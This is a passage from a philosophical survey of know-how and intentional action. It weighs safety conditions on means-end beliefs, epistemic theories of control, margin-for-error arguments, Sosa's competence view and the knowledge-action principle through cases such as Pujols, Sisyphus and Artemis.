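This reason fits badly with Pavese's account of means-end beliefs, which concern methods that are *sufficiently likely* to succeed. Babe Ruth's belief about his swing may be true in every relevant case, although he fails to hit a home run in most of them. By her standard for explanations, his know-how then explains only why he had a certain chance of hitting one. She could require the relevant cases to be ones in which the pitch and the swing are favorable, but in those cases much besides his belief explains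 his success.

Greco has a different reason for preferring relevant cases. Whether an explanation is good depends on what we take for granted. Jayden bakes some disappointing muffins, realises that he left out the salt, and makes a perfect second batch. If we take for granted that he can find the salt in his own kitchen, we want to know how he could tell that salt was missing. If we take for granted that he could tell, we want to know how he found the right jar. Now suppose that Jayden has an excellent palate but would not notice if someone had mislabelled the jars. His success looks well explained if we are wondering about his palate, but lucky if we are wondering about the jars. Greco accepts that Jayden's belief that the contents of this jar will improve the muffins is safe in the first context and unsafe in the second. No single ordering of cases by closeness could give both results.

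If know-how requires safety of this kind, whether Jayden knows how to improve his muffins depends on what the person discussing him is worried about. That may be acceptable for the word "knows", but it is harder to accept for the state that guides Jayden's baking, since he reaches for the same jar for the same reasons whatever anyone else is worried about.

Greco's other reason comes from a classroom game. Each student wins $10 if, without communicating, they all write down the same American state, other than the one they are in. The teacher announces that she grew up in Maine, and nobody would be surprised if they all wrote "Maine". But if she whispered it to each student and said she was telling no one else, the same agreement would be remarkable. Many philosophers think the difference is that after the announcement everyone knows about Maine, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so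 on without end. If safety depends on closeness, the levels run out, because each new level brings in slightly more distant cases, until some student is mistaken in one of them. If the context fixes a single set of relevant cases, the levels can continue. Defenders of closeness can deny that the explanation requires endless levels. The example also concerns people who must anticipate one another, so it gives little reason to think that a lone baker's know-how depends on context.

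Rashid, the cook who sometimes spoils complicated dishes, is another problem for Pavese's argument, though not a counterexample to her conclusion, which requires only his belief to be safe. Suppose that in 60 of 100 close cases he slips and spoils the dish, although his recipe is right in all 100. A second cook, Lena, never slips, but in 60 of her 100 close cases a repairman has reset her oven without telling her, and the baking time she believes is right would burn the dish. Each cook succeeds in 40 cases. If that is enough to show that Rashid's success was not a fluke, it also shows that Lena's was not, although her belief is false in most close cases. If it isn't enough, Rashid's know-how doesn't explain his success.

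Pavese could set Rashid's slips aside as irrelevant, but someone else could just as easily set the repairman aside, so she needs a reason to treat mistaken beliefs differently from clumsy execution. The best reason may be that an explanation that cites a belief should show what the belief contributed. To test this, we can suppose that neither cook slips and vary only what affects whether their beliefs are true. Rashid then succeeds in all 100 cases and Lena in 40. This version of the argument supports a safety condition on the belief without requiring the outcome to be safe.

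### Holding the learned belief fixed

Even this version doesn't show that the way a person acquired her belief matters. Alice's belief is supposed to be unsafe because there might easily have been no train to the Colosseum from the station nearest her hotel. But metro routes rarely change from one day to the next. There is still a close case in which her belief is false if she might easily have booked a hotel in another part of Rome, without such a train, and been just as optimistic there. If we hold fixed her hotel and the belief she sets out with, though, she reaches the Colosseum in nearly every close case. She was lucky that optimism gave her a true belief, but she needs no further luck to get there.

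Strevens's explanation of the marble also takes the basin for granted while varying the marble's starting point. Even if someone chose the basin on a whim and might easily have used a flat tray, it wouldn't be a fluke that a marble dropped into the basin came to rest at the bottom. Greco himself considers a game in which a player might easily have decided not to drop the marble. He suggests that the result can be robust under changes in where the marble starts, but not under changes in the player's decision. We can likewise say that Alice's success is robust given her belief, but not under changes in what her optimism leads her to believe.

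Suppose Anne Bonny believes that the way to take the ship is to board at the stern at midnight. In one version of the story, she is guessing, but the crew have left the stern unguarded at midnight for years. In another, a reliable informant has shown her last month's rota. The captain has since drawn lots for a new rota, which also happens to leave the stern unguarded then, although most draws would have put a guard there. If her belief stays fixed while the rota varies as it easily might have, she succeeds in nearly every case in the first version but fails in most cases in the second.

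Pavese's argument therefore counts against the pirate with the informant, whose belief is unsafe on the ordinary test, but not against the pirate who guessed, whose belief fails only the globalized test. Cath accepts ordinary safety for know-how and rejects only globalized safety, so the argument doesn't affect his position. Nora's belief about the route is likewise a good explanation of her arrival at the hut.

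A defender of globalized safety could insist that we haven't explained Nora's success until we have explained why she had the right route sheet. That demand is reasonable if the warden wants to know whether the box at the trailhead works, but it can't be a general condition on good explanations. A good account of the marble needn't explain how the basin got there, and an account of Ruth's home runs can be good even if he might easily have taken up another sport.

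### Whether a stable true belief explains as much

If ordinary safety is enough for a good explanation, it is unclear what knowledge adds to a true belief that could not easily have been false. Gibbons explains why we mention the truth of a person's beliefs instead of just describing their surroundings. To explain a successful weld from the welder's intentions and surroundings alone, we would have to list everything that can go wrong with a weld, and for that we would need to know how to weld. Saying that his beliefs about welding were true covers all these conditions at once. The point applies equally to beliefs that are stably true.

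Gibbons argues that truth is not enough, because a person can have a true belief about how to do something and still do it by accident. One of his examples, from Donald Davidson, is a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and believes that letting go would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that he loses his grip. But this climber presumably *knows* that letting go would rid him of the other man. The example shows that the belief has to cause the action in the right way, and knowledge doesn't guarantee that it will.

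Knowledge might still explain more when a task takes a long time, because good reasons can stop a person from abandoning a true belief. Pavese (2021), in *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility*, discusses a relevant case by Carter and Navarro. Ana and María work in a grenade factory during the Spanish Civil War. After years, they discover that their instructions were ambiguous and that they have been making grenades in different ways. Nobody at the factory can find out that Ana's grenades work and María's are duds. Carter and Navarro think that Ana no longer knows that her way is right but still knows how to make grenades. Pavese replies that Ana would be at a loss if asked to make one and would refuse to teach others, so she has lost the ability to make them intentionally.

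If Ana does stop working, it is because she has lost her confidence. A stubborn worker who held the same true belief for worse reasons would keep making grenades that worked. Success continues here because the belief is true and lasts, and good reasons are only one of the things that can make it last.

People may still find it natural to explain success by citing knowledge. Pavese, in *Factive Mindreading in the Folk Psychology of Action*, notes that several authors think we understand and predict behaviour partly by tracking states that guarantee truth, such as knowledge. Even if they are right, knowledge may be useful for this purpose mainly because people who know something usually have a true belief that will last.

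### Three lotteries

Gibbons's case for knowledge rests more heavily on lotteries, and it concerns whether success is intentional. Gibbons compares the story of Cindy's lottery with two others. She buys a ticket and wins in all three:

- The lottery is fair, and she knows that her chances are a million to one.
- The lottery is fair, but she mistakenly believes that someone has rigged it in her favour.
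- Someone has rigged the lottery in her favour, and she knows it.

He judges that Cindy wins intentionally only in the third story. In the second, she has a justified true belief that she will win, but her win is just as lucky as in the first, so he concludes that what she lacks is knowledge. Pavese adds the premise that anyone who knows how to do something is able to do it intentionally. If Cindy isn't able to win intentionally in the second story, she doesn't know how to win, so a justified true belief isn't enough for know-how.

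The knowledge Gibbons has in mind can't be certainty of success. Pavese discusses a bomber whose bomb will fail only if she wins a lottery with a trillion tickets. The bomber seems to kill her victim intentionally, although on the usual view she doesn't know that she will lose the lottery. Pavese answers that the bomber knows the bomb is sufficiently likely to go off, and that this is the knowledge an intentional killing requires.

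Cath's distinction offers another explanation of the second story, since Cindy needed downstream luck as well as upstream luck. Pavese's own account of means-end beliefs strengthens this objection. Although Cindy is right that she will win, on that account her belief that buying a ticket is a way to win is false in a fair lottery, because the method is far too unlikely to succeed. The second story therefore can't show that a true belief about a method is insufficient.

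Pavese redescribes the case so that Cindy buys a particular ticket that she correctly believes to be the winner. This removes the downstream luck only if the winner is already settled, as it is with a scratch card. Many people will still deny that Cindy wins intentionally in that case, but Gibbons mentions an explanation that doesn't involve knowledge. She got what she wanted, but not in the way she intended, because she meant to win a rigged lottery and nobody had rigged it. He notes that this explanation doesn't work for Harry, whose plan was simply to press the button and blow up the house. That plan went as intended, so Gibbons thinks Harry's lack of knowledge explains why his action was unintentional. But Cath's appeal to downstream luck explains this case without mentioning knowledge.

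Fred, who guesses the code that prevents a nuclear explosion, is a better example for Pavese. She imagines that he also comes to believe, out of sheer optimism, that his guess is right, and she thinks this makes his success no more intentional. His plan works exactly as he means it to, and the code was fixed all along. But Fred has no reason to trust his guess, so the example may show only that intentional success requires a *reasonable* true belief. If he instead took the code from a manual he had every reason to trust, and the code was correct only because of a misprint, he would be in much the same position as Charlie with the light bulb, about whom philosophers disagree.

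Pavese also describes Daniel, who has instructions to stop at any barn he finds on a certain road. Unknown to him, nearly all the barns there are fakes. He passes the first because it offers too little shade, and stops at the second, which is the only real one. Pavese denies that he intentionally stopped at a barn, since he would have stopped at the fake if it had been shadier. Daniel's belief is reasonable and his plan goes as he intended, so this case avoids the problems with Cindy and Fred. The verdict is controversial because some philosophers think a person in Daniel's position knows he is looking at a barn. Daniel also differs from Charlie, who has finished learning before he picks up a bulb and can reuse what he has learned. Daniel has to identify a barn as part of carrying out his instructions, so bad luck in identifying barns would spoil his next attempt.

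### From a lucky belief to a lucky action

Pavese also offers an argument that is meant to rely less on judgments about cases:

1. If an action is intentional, it is under the person's control.
2. If an action is too lucky, it is not under the person's control.
3. If an action is based on a belief about how to perform it that is true by Gettier's kind of luck, the action is too lucky.

It follows that such an action is not intentional. To support the third premise, Pavese proposes that a success is too lucky if the person fails in many of the sufficiently close cases in which she tries. An archer who knows how to shoot will miss in some close cases, because a passer-by distracts her or a gust of wind catches the arrow. An archer whose belief about how to shoot is true only by luck will miss in those cases and also in the close cases in which her belief is false, so she misses more often.

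But an archer can miss more often without missing in *many* close cases. Suppose the archer with knowledge misses in five close cases out of 100 and the one with the lucky belief misses in eight. It would be strange if three extra misses put the shot beyond the second archer's control, since a slightly windier day could add as many to the first archer's total. In the same essay, Pavese says a batter who fails 19 times out of 20 can still bat intentionally the one time he succeeds. He fails in many of the close cases in which he tries, so Pavese's condition implies that his success is too lucky to be intentional. She could avoid this implication by letting "many" depend on the difficulty of the task, but then the second archer's three extra misses may not matter.

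The other weakness in her support for the third premise is more serious for methods that people learn. She assumes that a belief that is true by Gettier's kind of luck is false in some close cases, but Charlie's belief about changing a bulb is true in all of them. Cath makes a similar point by comparing Bob, who learned to fly from an impostor, with Joe, who received the same advice from an honest instructor and used a simulator that worked correctly by design. In normal circumstances, Bob would succeed just as often as Joe, so the luck in Bob's training adds no failures that could make his flying too lucky.

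Pavese replies that, unlike Joe, Bob doesn't know what he is doing while he flies, because he doesn't know that his instructions lead to successful flying. She points out that it sounds odd to say that Bob landed the plane intentionally but didn't know that he was landing it by following the instructions. This reply may persuade someone who already thinks that control requires knowledge, but it again relies on how a sentence about a lucky learner sounds.

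## Control, competence and intentional action

When Pavese says that Bob doesn't know what he is doing as he lands the plane, she is talking about his belief that he is landing, not his belief that following his instructions is a way for him to land. Beliefs about what one is doing are usually much easier to get wrong than beliefs about methods. When Babe Ruth swung and missed, his belief about his swing stayed true, but any belief he had that he was hitting a home run was false. So if people act intentionally only when they know what they are doing, and knowledge has to be safe, intentional action requires far more robustness than a safety condition on means-end beliefs would.

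Elizabeth Anscombe made this requirement famous in her book *Intention*. If a man sawing a plank says he didn't know he was sawing it, we doubt that he was sawing it intentionally. For many years, most philosophers of action rejected the requirement because of a counterexample by Donald Davidson, but some have recently defended it.

### Control as a kind of knowledge

Beddor and Pavese, in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, start from the platitude that whatever people do intentionally is under their control. Ryle's clown controls his tumble, and the clumsy man does not. They then explain control in terms of knowledge. On their epistemic theory of control, a person is in control of doing something at a given time if and only if:

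- she knows at that time that she is doing it, and
- she knows this in virtue of exercising her knowledge of how to do it.

The clumsy man may realise halfway down that he is falling, but he doesn't know it through any skill at falling. Fred, who guesses the code that saves the reactor, fails both conditions, because he doesn't know that he is entering the right code or how to enter it.

A rival theory could leave out knowledge and say that people control an action if they can adjust what they do to keep it on course. Beddor and Pavese reply that adjusting an action requires monitoring it, and that successful monitoring seems to be the same as knowing what one is doing. To show that justified true belief would not be enough, they describe Artemis, the goddess of the hunt, who shoots at what looks like a deer. It is a papier-mâché statue good enough to fool anyone, but her arrow goes straight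 through it and hits a real deer behind it. She has a justified true belief that she is shooting a deer, but she doesn't know it and doesn't shoot the deer intentionally.

The verdict seems right, but the rival theory can also yield it, without reference to knowledge. If the deer had wandered off, Artemis would have kept aiming at the statue, so she was in no position to adjust her shot to the deer.

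Carter and Shepherd (2023), in *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control*, also suspect that the theory is circular. It explains control in terms of exercising know-how, which presumably means carrying out an intention in the right way. A nervous man who means to knock over a glass, but does so only because his hand shakes, has not exercised know-how. But the most natural account of "the right way" is that the person is in control. Carter and Shepherd allow that a defender could avoid the circle by treating the exercise of a competence as basic, and they rely more on counterexamples.

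### Mopping with dirtier and dirtier water

Piñeros Glasscock, in *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity*, argues against a stronger claim than Beddor and Pavese's, namely that anyone who is doing something intentionally knows that she is doing it intentionally. He imagines that Hades orders Sisyphus to mop the floors of the Underworld with water from the river Acheron. The water is clean at noon but gradually gets dirtier, and by midnight it is much filthier than the floors. Sisyphus mops with full attention throughout, certain at noon that he is cleaning the floors and certain at midnight that he is not.

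The argument applies Williamson's margin for error to moments a millisecond apart, which Sisyphus cannot tell from one another. In Beddor and Pavese's reconstruction it runs as follows:

1. At noon, Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors.
2. By the claim under attack, he knows that he is intentionally cleaning them.
3. By the margin for error, he is still intentionally cleaning them one millisecond later.
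4. By the claim under attack, he knows this as well, so he is still intentionally cleaning them a millisecond after that.

After 43.2 million rounds, one for each millisecond between noon and midnight, we reach the false conclusion that Sisyphus is cleaning the floors with filth. We also get a contradiction by looking only at the last moment when he is intentionally cleaning. The claim implies that he knows at that moment that he is intentionally cleaning, but the margin for error implies that he doesn't, because a millisecond later he no longer is.

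A defender of the claim might say that Sisyphus is still cleaning the floors at midnight but not succeeding, just as someone can be crossing a road without ever reaching the other side. Piñeros Glasscock replies that someone in a desert, many kilometres from the nearest road, can't be crossing a road, whatever they intend. What a person is doing depends partly on their surroundings, and Sisyphus isn't cleaning the floors if the water is dirtying them.

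Another reply draws on Anscombe's view that we don't find out what we are doing by watching ourselves. She compares an agent to a director who puts up a building he cannot see, purely by giving orders, and who knows what is going on because he ordered it. If intentions settle what people are doing, perhaps the usual margins for error don't apply. Piñeros Glasscock modifies her example so that the electrician carries out every order perfectly, but all the other workers are disobedient or incompetent. The director's belief that the electrician is doing as he ordered is true, but it still doesn't seem to be knowledge, since he would have believed the same of any of the others. He can't tell which workers are obedient just by giving orders, much as Sisyphus can't tell how dirty the water is just by intending to clean.

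Some philosophers have rejected the margin for error. Beddor and Pavese accept it but give up the claim that people always know that they are acting *intentionally*. They require only that someone who is intentionally cleaning the floors knows that she is cleaning them. So Sisyphus knows at noon that he is cleaning, and by the margin for error he is still cleaning a millisecond later. But it doesn't follow that he is still cleaning *intentionally*, so we cannot apply the requirement again to continue the chain.

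This escape has an odd consequence. Suppose that the water stops doing any good at 6:00, and that Sisyphus can judge how dirty it is only to within the amount of dirt that twenty minutes of mopping adds. From 5:40 until 6:00, he is cleaning the floors without knowing it. According to Beddor and Pavese, he is therefore not cleaning them intentionally, although he is moving the same mop with the same strokes for the same purpose as at 5:30, and the floors are getting cleaner. They could answer that by 5:50 he only hopes that the water is still good enough. That answer has some appeal, but the only change in what he is doing is that he has become less sure of himself.

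Beddor and Pavese point out a further drawback. Anscombe thought that some actions, such as greeting someone, are essentially intentional, meaning that nobody can do them unintentionally. Suppose that Diogenes has to greet each soul who steps off Charon's ferry, one every minute. He starts the day with hearty greetings and gets wearier until, at midnight, he doesn't greet the last soul at all. If every greeting is intentional, then he knows that he is greeting the first soul, so by the margin for error he greets the second, and he greets that one intentionally too. Repeating these steps, as in the earlier chain, leads to the false conclusion that he greets the last soul. Beddor and Pavese therefore deny that any action is essentially intentional.

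They support the denial with the case of Glen, who is visiting a country where people greet each other by waving the right hand and consider waving the left an insult. A mischievous taxi driver tells him the opposite. Glen tries to wave his left hand at an acquaintance, mixes up left and right as he often does, and waves his right. The acquaintance smiles and waves back. Glen has greeted him, but only by accident. Beddor and Pavese suggest that Anscombe's examples involve, at most, an intention of some kind, which may misfire as Glen's did.

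Glen's case is convincing, but it doesn't remove the difficulty about Diogenes. Late in the evening, Diogenes means to greet one last soul, and does so with a nod so feeble that it barely counts as a greeting. He isn't mistaken or misinformed. Beddor and Pavese have to say that he doesn't greet this soul intentionally, and the only reason is that the nod came so close to not being a greeting that he couldn't know it was one.

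Piñeros Glasscock would rather keep the natural verdicts and loosen the link between intentional action and knowledge. He suggests that the function of the will may be to give people knowledge of what they are doing, just as the function of perception may be to give them knowledge of their surroundings. Someone can see a real barn in a field of fakes without being in a position to know that it is a barn. Likewise, a person in difficult circumstances can act intentionally without knowing what she is doing. Beddor and Pavese object that if intentional action requires knowledge only in normal circumstances, we can no longer explain Fred's failure to enter the code intentionally by saying that he doesn't know he is entering it.

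### Surprises and flukes

Davidson's counterexample is more ordinary than the Sisyphus case. A man writes heavily on a stack of paper interleaved with carbon sheets, intending to make ten legible copies. He has no confidence that the impression is reaching the bottom of the stack. Davidson holds that if it is, the man is certainly making ten copies intentionally, although he doesn't know that he is.

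Michael Thompson and Will Small reply that it depends on how many attempts the man has. Normally he would check the stack, take out the good copies and write again on what was left. In that case he is making ten copies all along and knows it, just as a driver on her way to a friend's house knows that she is driving there even while taking a wrong turning. If he has only one attempt, Thompson and Small agree that he doesn't know that he is making ten copies, but they deny that he makes them intentionally. Thompson likens him to someone who buys a lottery ticket in order to win. Ordinary opinion seems to favour Davidson. Piñeros Glasscock says that people in his own online studies generally judged that someone in this sort of case acts intentionally but without knowledge, although he doesn't readily share the intuition himself.

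Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, argues that Thompson and Small confuse two ways of being lucky. A success is surprising if the person didn't expect it, and it is a fluke if it doesn't come from her know-how. A player who wins unless a die lands on the number she named should not be surprised to win, but she doesn't win intentionally. A dancer with stage fright may be convinced that she will stumble over a difficult step and be astonished when she gets it right, but she still performs it intentionally.

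People can know how to do something without knowing that they know how. Kirley's example is Michelle, who hasn't practised for a long time and wonders whether she still knows how to play the *Moonlight Sonata*. Her question is reasonable, and she can settle it by trying to play the piece. The man with one attempt at his ten copies may be in the same position.

To decide whether he is, Kirley asks whether we can judge the person's choice of means, and the way she carries it out, as more or less intelligent given her goal. Peter, a chess player short of time, remembers that one of two procedures will force checkmate but not which. He picks one at random and wins. His pick was neither clever nor stupid, so his win was a fluke. On her first evening, the guest who chose the left button on a whim was in the same position as Peter. The copier presses hard because he has only one attempt, and he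 writes as easily as he would if he were making two copies or five. Kirley concludes that his success comes from know-how. That conclusion depends on how we fill in the story. If hardly anyone could press hard enough to get through ten sheets, pressing hard would still be the sensible thing to try, but success would not show much skill. But Kirley's point against Thompson and Small needs only one version of the story in which the man's doubts are compatible with his skill.

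### Failing more often than not

Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, think the copier is a poor example because Davidson says so little about how much control he has. They prefer the baseball player Albert Pujols. In 2003 he batted .359, getting a hit in about 36 of every 100 official attempts, when the major league average was .263. Suppose he swings with great control, believes he is getting a hit, and gets one. Shepherd and Carter think he got it intentionally, since otherwise hardly anyone in baseball ever gets a hit intentionally. But he failed nearly two times in three, so he didn't know as he swung that he was getting a hit.

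They conclude that intentional action tolerates more failure in similar circumstances than knowledge does. This conclusion doesn't depend on a safety condition for knowledge. A theory that requires beliefs to be formed reliably would give the same result, because the required reliability is surely closer to 90% than to Pujols's batting average. So would a theory that requires a knower to be able to rule out the relevant alternatives, since hitting the ball straight to a fielder is about as relevant an alternative as there could be.

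Kirley's die player helps to explain why tolerance for failure differs in this way. She wins five times in six but doesn't win intentionally, while Pujols succeeds intentionally even though he succeeds less than half as often. So how often someone would fail in similar cases cannot determine whether a success was intentional. It matters much more whether the success was due to what the person did. This is a problem for any view on which an action is intentional only if the person would succeed in most close cases.

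Shepherd and Carter concede that Pujols may sometimes know that he is getting a hit, for example if he spots a pitch early and sees exactly how to meet it. His average over a season would then be the wrong figure. Kirley raises another doubt about sports in which an opponent tries to prevent success. The right swing often depends on what the pitcher is about to do, and if the batter has to guess, his choice of swing may be partly a fluke. But many of Shepherd and Carter's examples involve no opponent, and it is hard to call success in them a guess. Professional golfers hole a little over half of their putts from eight feet. Rick shaves over a rough patch of skin in the same careful way every time, and only sometimes avoids drawing blood.

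Beddor and Pavese mention two responses to the copier case that would also apply here. They could deny that these successes are intentional, which is hard to accept for the golfer. Or they could weaken the theory so that a person in control need only know that she is taking a possible means to her goal. Carter and Shepherd answer that the means can be risky too. The footballer Megan Rapinoe might take a free kick by putting a certain spin on the ball, and have only a 65% chance of getting the spin right. Someone defending the weaker theory could fall back on a simpler means, such as kicking the ball. Carter and Shepherd think that even this could fail often enough to rule out knowledge, but they admit that kicking isn't the most natural example, and for most actions there seems to be something the agent knows she is doing.

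Piñeros Glasscock also argues against this retreat. Suppose you are blindfolded and moving one finger while a drug slowly takes away your power to move it. It feels the same to you throughout. At some moment you are still moving the finger, but you are so close to not moving it that you cannot know you are moving it. Moving a finger is about as simple as actions get. One could retreat again and claim only that you know you are trying to move it, but he thinks that someone dozing off can pass just as gradually from trying to move a finger to merely having the thought of moving it.

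Pavese gives the same answer here as she did about the bomber, who needs to know only that her method is sufficiently likely to succeed. Pujols can know this about his swing even though he will probably be out. Shepherd and Carter respond with the example of Ticha, a good basketball player who always underrates herself. She has a 50% chance of making a certain shot but thinks her chance is nearer 25%. She makes the shot, apparently intentionally, although her belief about her chances is false. But Pavese doesn't require Ticha to know her exact chances. If a 20% chance is sufficient for a shot of this difficulty, Ticha correctly believes that her chance is sufficient. Shepherd and Carter would need a player who underrates herself so much that she puts her chance below any reasonable threshold.

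The reply works because Pavese replaces a belief about what one is doing with a belief about a method. The cases of Pujols, Rick and the golfer count strongly against the view that people must know they are succeeding, but not against a safety condition on means-end beliefs, because all three could have safe beliefs about their methods.

Carter and Shepherd have another case that does bear on means-end beliefs. A skilled batter faces softball-style underarm pitching, which he has never seen before. He has no opinion on whether his usual way of batting will work, but he tries it for want of anything better, and his quick eye and reflexes make it work fairly well. Carter and Shepherd think he was in control of making contact, though he had no belief that his method was a way to do so. This resembles Setiya's case of Mary and her fist, but it is harder for a defender of the belief requirement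 to dismiss, because batting does involve a method. The defender can say that until the batter has seen the method work, he is experimenting, and all he does intentionally is try it out. Kirley's pianist is a problem for this reply. Michelle is also experimenting when she sits down at the piano, but if she gets to the end of the sonata, she has surely played it intentionally.

### Skill, shape and situation

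So far, both sides have assumed that knowledge needs a good deal of robustness, and have argued about whether intentional action needs as much. Ernest Sosa, who had once proposed replacing sensitivity with safety, came to think that knowledge needs less. He compares a belief with an archer's shot. A shot is fully successful, or "apt", only if it is accurate *because* it is skilful. Similarly, a belief is knowledge if it is apt, meaning that the person reaches the truth through competence.

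Carter and Pritchard's archer was lucky that no freak gust came. The shot is apt in this sense, although it isn't safe in the ordinary sense. The corresponding case for belief is a person who looks at the one real barn among fakes. Sosa says that she knows it is a barn, because she gets it right through good eyesight in good light.

On Sosa's account, a complete competence has three parts. The archer needs the underlying skill, which she keeps even when she is asleep. She also has to be in the right shape (awake, sober and attentive) and in a suitable situation, with enough light and no strong wind. This suggests a weaker kind of safety. We keep the archer's skill as it is, consider only suitable combinations of shape and situation, and ask whether she would hit the target if she tried. Cases with a gust are excluded because a gust makes the situation unsuitable. It doesn't matter how easily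 the situation could have been unsuitable.

Sosa thinks ordinary safety is too strong mainly because of dreams. *Safety and dream scepticism in Sosa's epistemology* (Carter and Cowan 2024) sets out and defends his argument. You believe that there is a computer in front of you. People dream every night, so you could easily have been dreaming. If dreamers have real beliefs, and form them in the same way as people who are awake, then in a close case you hold this belief and it is false. Ordinary safety would then threaten much of what we take ourselves to know by looking.

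A defender of ordinary safety can argue that dreams are not close enough to matter because they are too bizarre to contain such mundane beliefs. Carter and Cowan respond by citing research in which 60–75% of dream reports drew on events of the previous day. The defender can also say that a dreamer isn't looking at anything, so her belief has a different basis. Carter and Cowan reply with the case of Carney, who has a brain lesion that would make him hallucinate a barn if he looked at any barn-like structure except the one he is now looking at. If hallucinations never count against beliefs based on sight, his belief that he is looking at a barn is safe, yet he doesn't seem to know it.

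The weakest part of the argument is its assumption about how many close cases are dreams. If safety requires truth in most close cases, dreams would have to make up a large share of them for the argument to work, and Carter and Cowan admit they have no compelling reason to think that dreams do. They can still say it would be strange if someone who falls asleep easily had less secure knowledge while awake than someone who sleeps badly. They conclude that there is some reason to prefer a safety condition relative to skill, shape and situation. Such a condition excludes dreams, since a sleeper is in no shape to use her eyes.

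Sosa holds that this condition applies to both knowledge and action, because he thinks both are exercises of competence. Critics reply that it applies to neither, because people can exercise the same kind of competence under different combinations of shape and situation. A case that Carter and Shepherd use for another purpose illustrates the problem. Ichiro bats .350 against left-handed pitchers who throw fastballs, better than anyone else in the league, and a poor .150 against everyone else. When he gets a hit from a left-hander's fastball, he gets it through skill. But if the suitable situations are those in which competent batters generally do well, Ichiro would do badly in most of them. If we instead define them to suit Ichiro, other good batters may do badly in them.

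The obvious repair is to give each person her own list of suitable conditions. This is reasonable, since nobody thinks that a left-handed archer has to shoot well with a right-handed bow. But it carries the risk that Ludușan saw in narrowing the circumstances of know-how, which is that nobody could then fail. We also have to relax the condition itself, because Pujols in perfect shape, facing an ordinary pitcher on a fine day, would still fail more often than not. He meets the condition only if "would succeed" means "would succeed as often as a competent batter does".

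### Artemis and the shielded deer

Carter and Shepherd change the story of Artemis to produce a skilful success in a fragile setting. There is no statue this time. She sees ten deer in a field, chooses one, and hits it from a distance at which she reliably hits. Unknown to her, invisible force fields surround the other nine and would have turned her arrow aside. The views give different accounts of her shot:

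| View | Does she know that she is shooting a deer? | Her shot |
|---|---|---|
| Beddor and Pavese, if the shields prevent knowledge | No | Not under her control, so not intentional |
| Beddor and Pavese, if they don't | Yes | Under her control |
| Piñeros Glasscock | No, if the shields are like fake barns | Can be intentional |
| Carter and Shepherd | No | Under her control |
| Kirley | Doesn't matter | Intentional, if it comes from her know-how |
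| Sosa | Yes | Succeeds through competence |

Carter and Shepherd think that both options are bad for Beddor and Pavese. If the nearness of the shielded deer takes away Artemis's control, then a woman dancing the macarena, as she has hundreds of times, is not in control of her steps if a maniac across the world is tossing a coin to decide whether to blow up the planet. One could reply that the explosion would destroy the dancer, not just spoil her dance. So they add a second case, in which a drug has paralysed and numbed a patient's hand. The drug usually lasts well past noon, but today it has worn off by then. He believes, on bad information, that he can clench his fist at noon, and he does. He seems to be in control of his fist, though he could easily have failed to move it.

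The other option is to say that Artemis does know that she is shooting a deer. Carter and Shepherd object that this means giving up the widely held view that knowledge has to be safe. The objection is too strong, because Artemis's belief that she is shooting *this* deer, like Nora's belief about her route, fails only the globalized test. Most of the non-philosophers who read about Charlie's shelf of manuals still credited him with knowledge. Beddor and Pavese could therefore keep Artemis's control and her knowledge by rejecting globalized safety and keeping ordinary safety. They would still have no good answer about the golfer, who misses his eight-foot putt nearly half the time even after he has chosen his line.

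## When a belief about a method is good enough to act on

A golfer who misses nearly half his eight-foot putts still knows how to putt, but he would be foolish to bet his house on making the next one. Whether a person can rely on a belief about a method depends partly on what she stands to lose if the method fails.

### The road to Larissa

In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates compares a guide who knows the way to Larissa with one who has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road to take. He thinks the second will guide travellers just as well. Meno objects that a man with knowledge will always find the right way, whereas a man with right opinion will find it only sometimes. Socrates answers that a man with right opinion will find the right way for as long as he holds that opinion.

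Socrates and Meno seem to be holding different things fixed. Socrates starts with a guide who already has the correct opinion, just as we counted Nora's chances from when she set out. Meno may be thinking of all the opinions that such a guide could have picked up.

Meno then wonders why anyone values knowledge more than true opinion. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which according to legend ran away unless someone tied them down. People don't keep true opinions for long, he says, unless they work out why the opinions are true. Doing so ties the opinions down and turns them into knowledge.

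The danger here is that the guide will abandon his opinion about the road to Larissa. He may do so at the first fork, when a confident stranger tells him that he has gone wrong. His opinion is about as safe as a belief can be on the ordinary test, since roads to Larissa rarely change, but that safety doesn't protect against his giving it up.

### The burglar who kept looking

Timothy Williamson makes a similar point about explaining what people do. McGlynn (2008) discusses his example of a burglar who spends all night ransacking a house, although the risk of arrest grows the longer he stays. Williamson explains this by saying that the burglar knew there was a diamond in the house. True belief alone would explain less. If the burglar had believed there was a diamond in the house only because someone had wrongly told him it was under the bed, he would probably have looked there, found nothing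 and gone home.

A blog post, *reply to holmen on williamson* (2009), objects that conviction is enough to explain the burglar's persistence. It describes an exact double of the burglar who is equally convinced and searches in the same way, although an extremely improbable quantum event has made his belief false. The double shows that a man can persist without knowledge, but Williamson's claim is about what we can predict at the start of the night. A burglar who knows is more likely to still be convinced at dawn than one whose true belief might rest on a mistake.

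Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, give a better reply, using another of Williamson's examples. A man knocks at your door while you hide inside. If he knows you are in, your silence won't change his mind, and he will take offence. If he only has a true belief that you are in, he may have inferred it from something false, notice this while he waits, and leave without taking offence. Magnus and Cohen accept that knowledge may predict his anger better than true belief does, but argue that a true belief *that will survive scrutiny* predicts it equally well. It may even do better, because people sometimes forget what they know or argue themselves out of it.

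One could object that this describes the belief by what will happen to it later. Magnus and Cohen answer that whatever will make it last is already present when he knocks. That seems right, and it fits the case of the stubborn worker in the grenade factory.

### Acting on what one knows

In *Knowledge and Action*, Hawthorne and Stanley connect knowledge with action, starting from how people criticise one another. Hannah and Sarah are looking for a restaurant. Hannah follows a hunch down the wrong street instead of asking for directions, and Sarah can fairly complain that Hannah didn't know the restaurant was on that street. A sous-chef is told to take a cake out of the oven if it is done. If he takes it out without knowing whether it is, we doubt his competence, even if the cake is perfect.

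Good reasons for a belief do not always seem to be enough to act on it. Mordechai goes missing in a war, and after five years his wife reasonably assumes that he is dead and remarries. When he comes back from captivity, he can complain that she shouldn't have remarried without knowing that he was dead.

Hawthorne and Stanley conclude that a person should treat something as a reason for acting only if she knows it. They add that knowing it is also sufficient when her best option depends on whether it is true. This is their version of the knowledge-action principle. It implies that the guest may reason "the left button lights the boiler, so I'll press it" on her second evening but not on her first.

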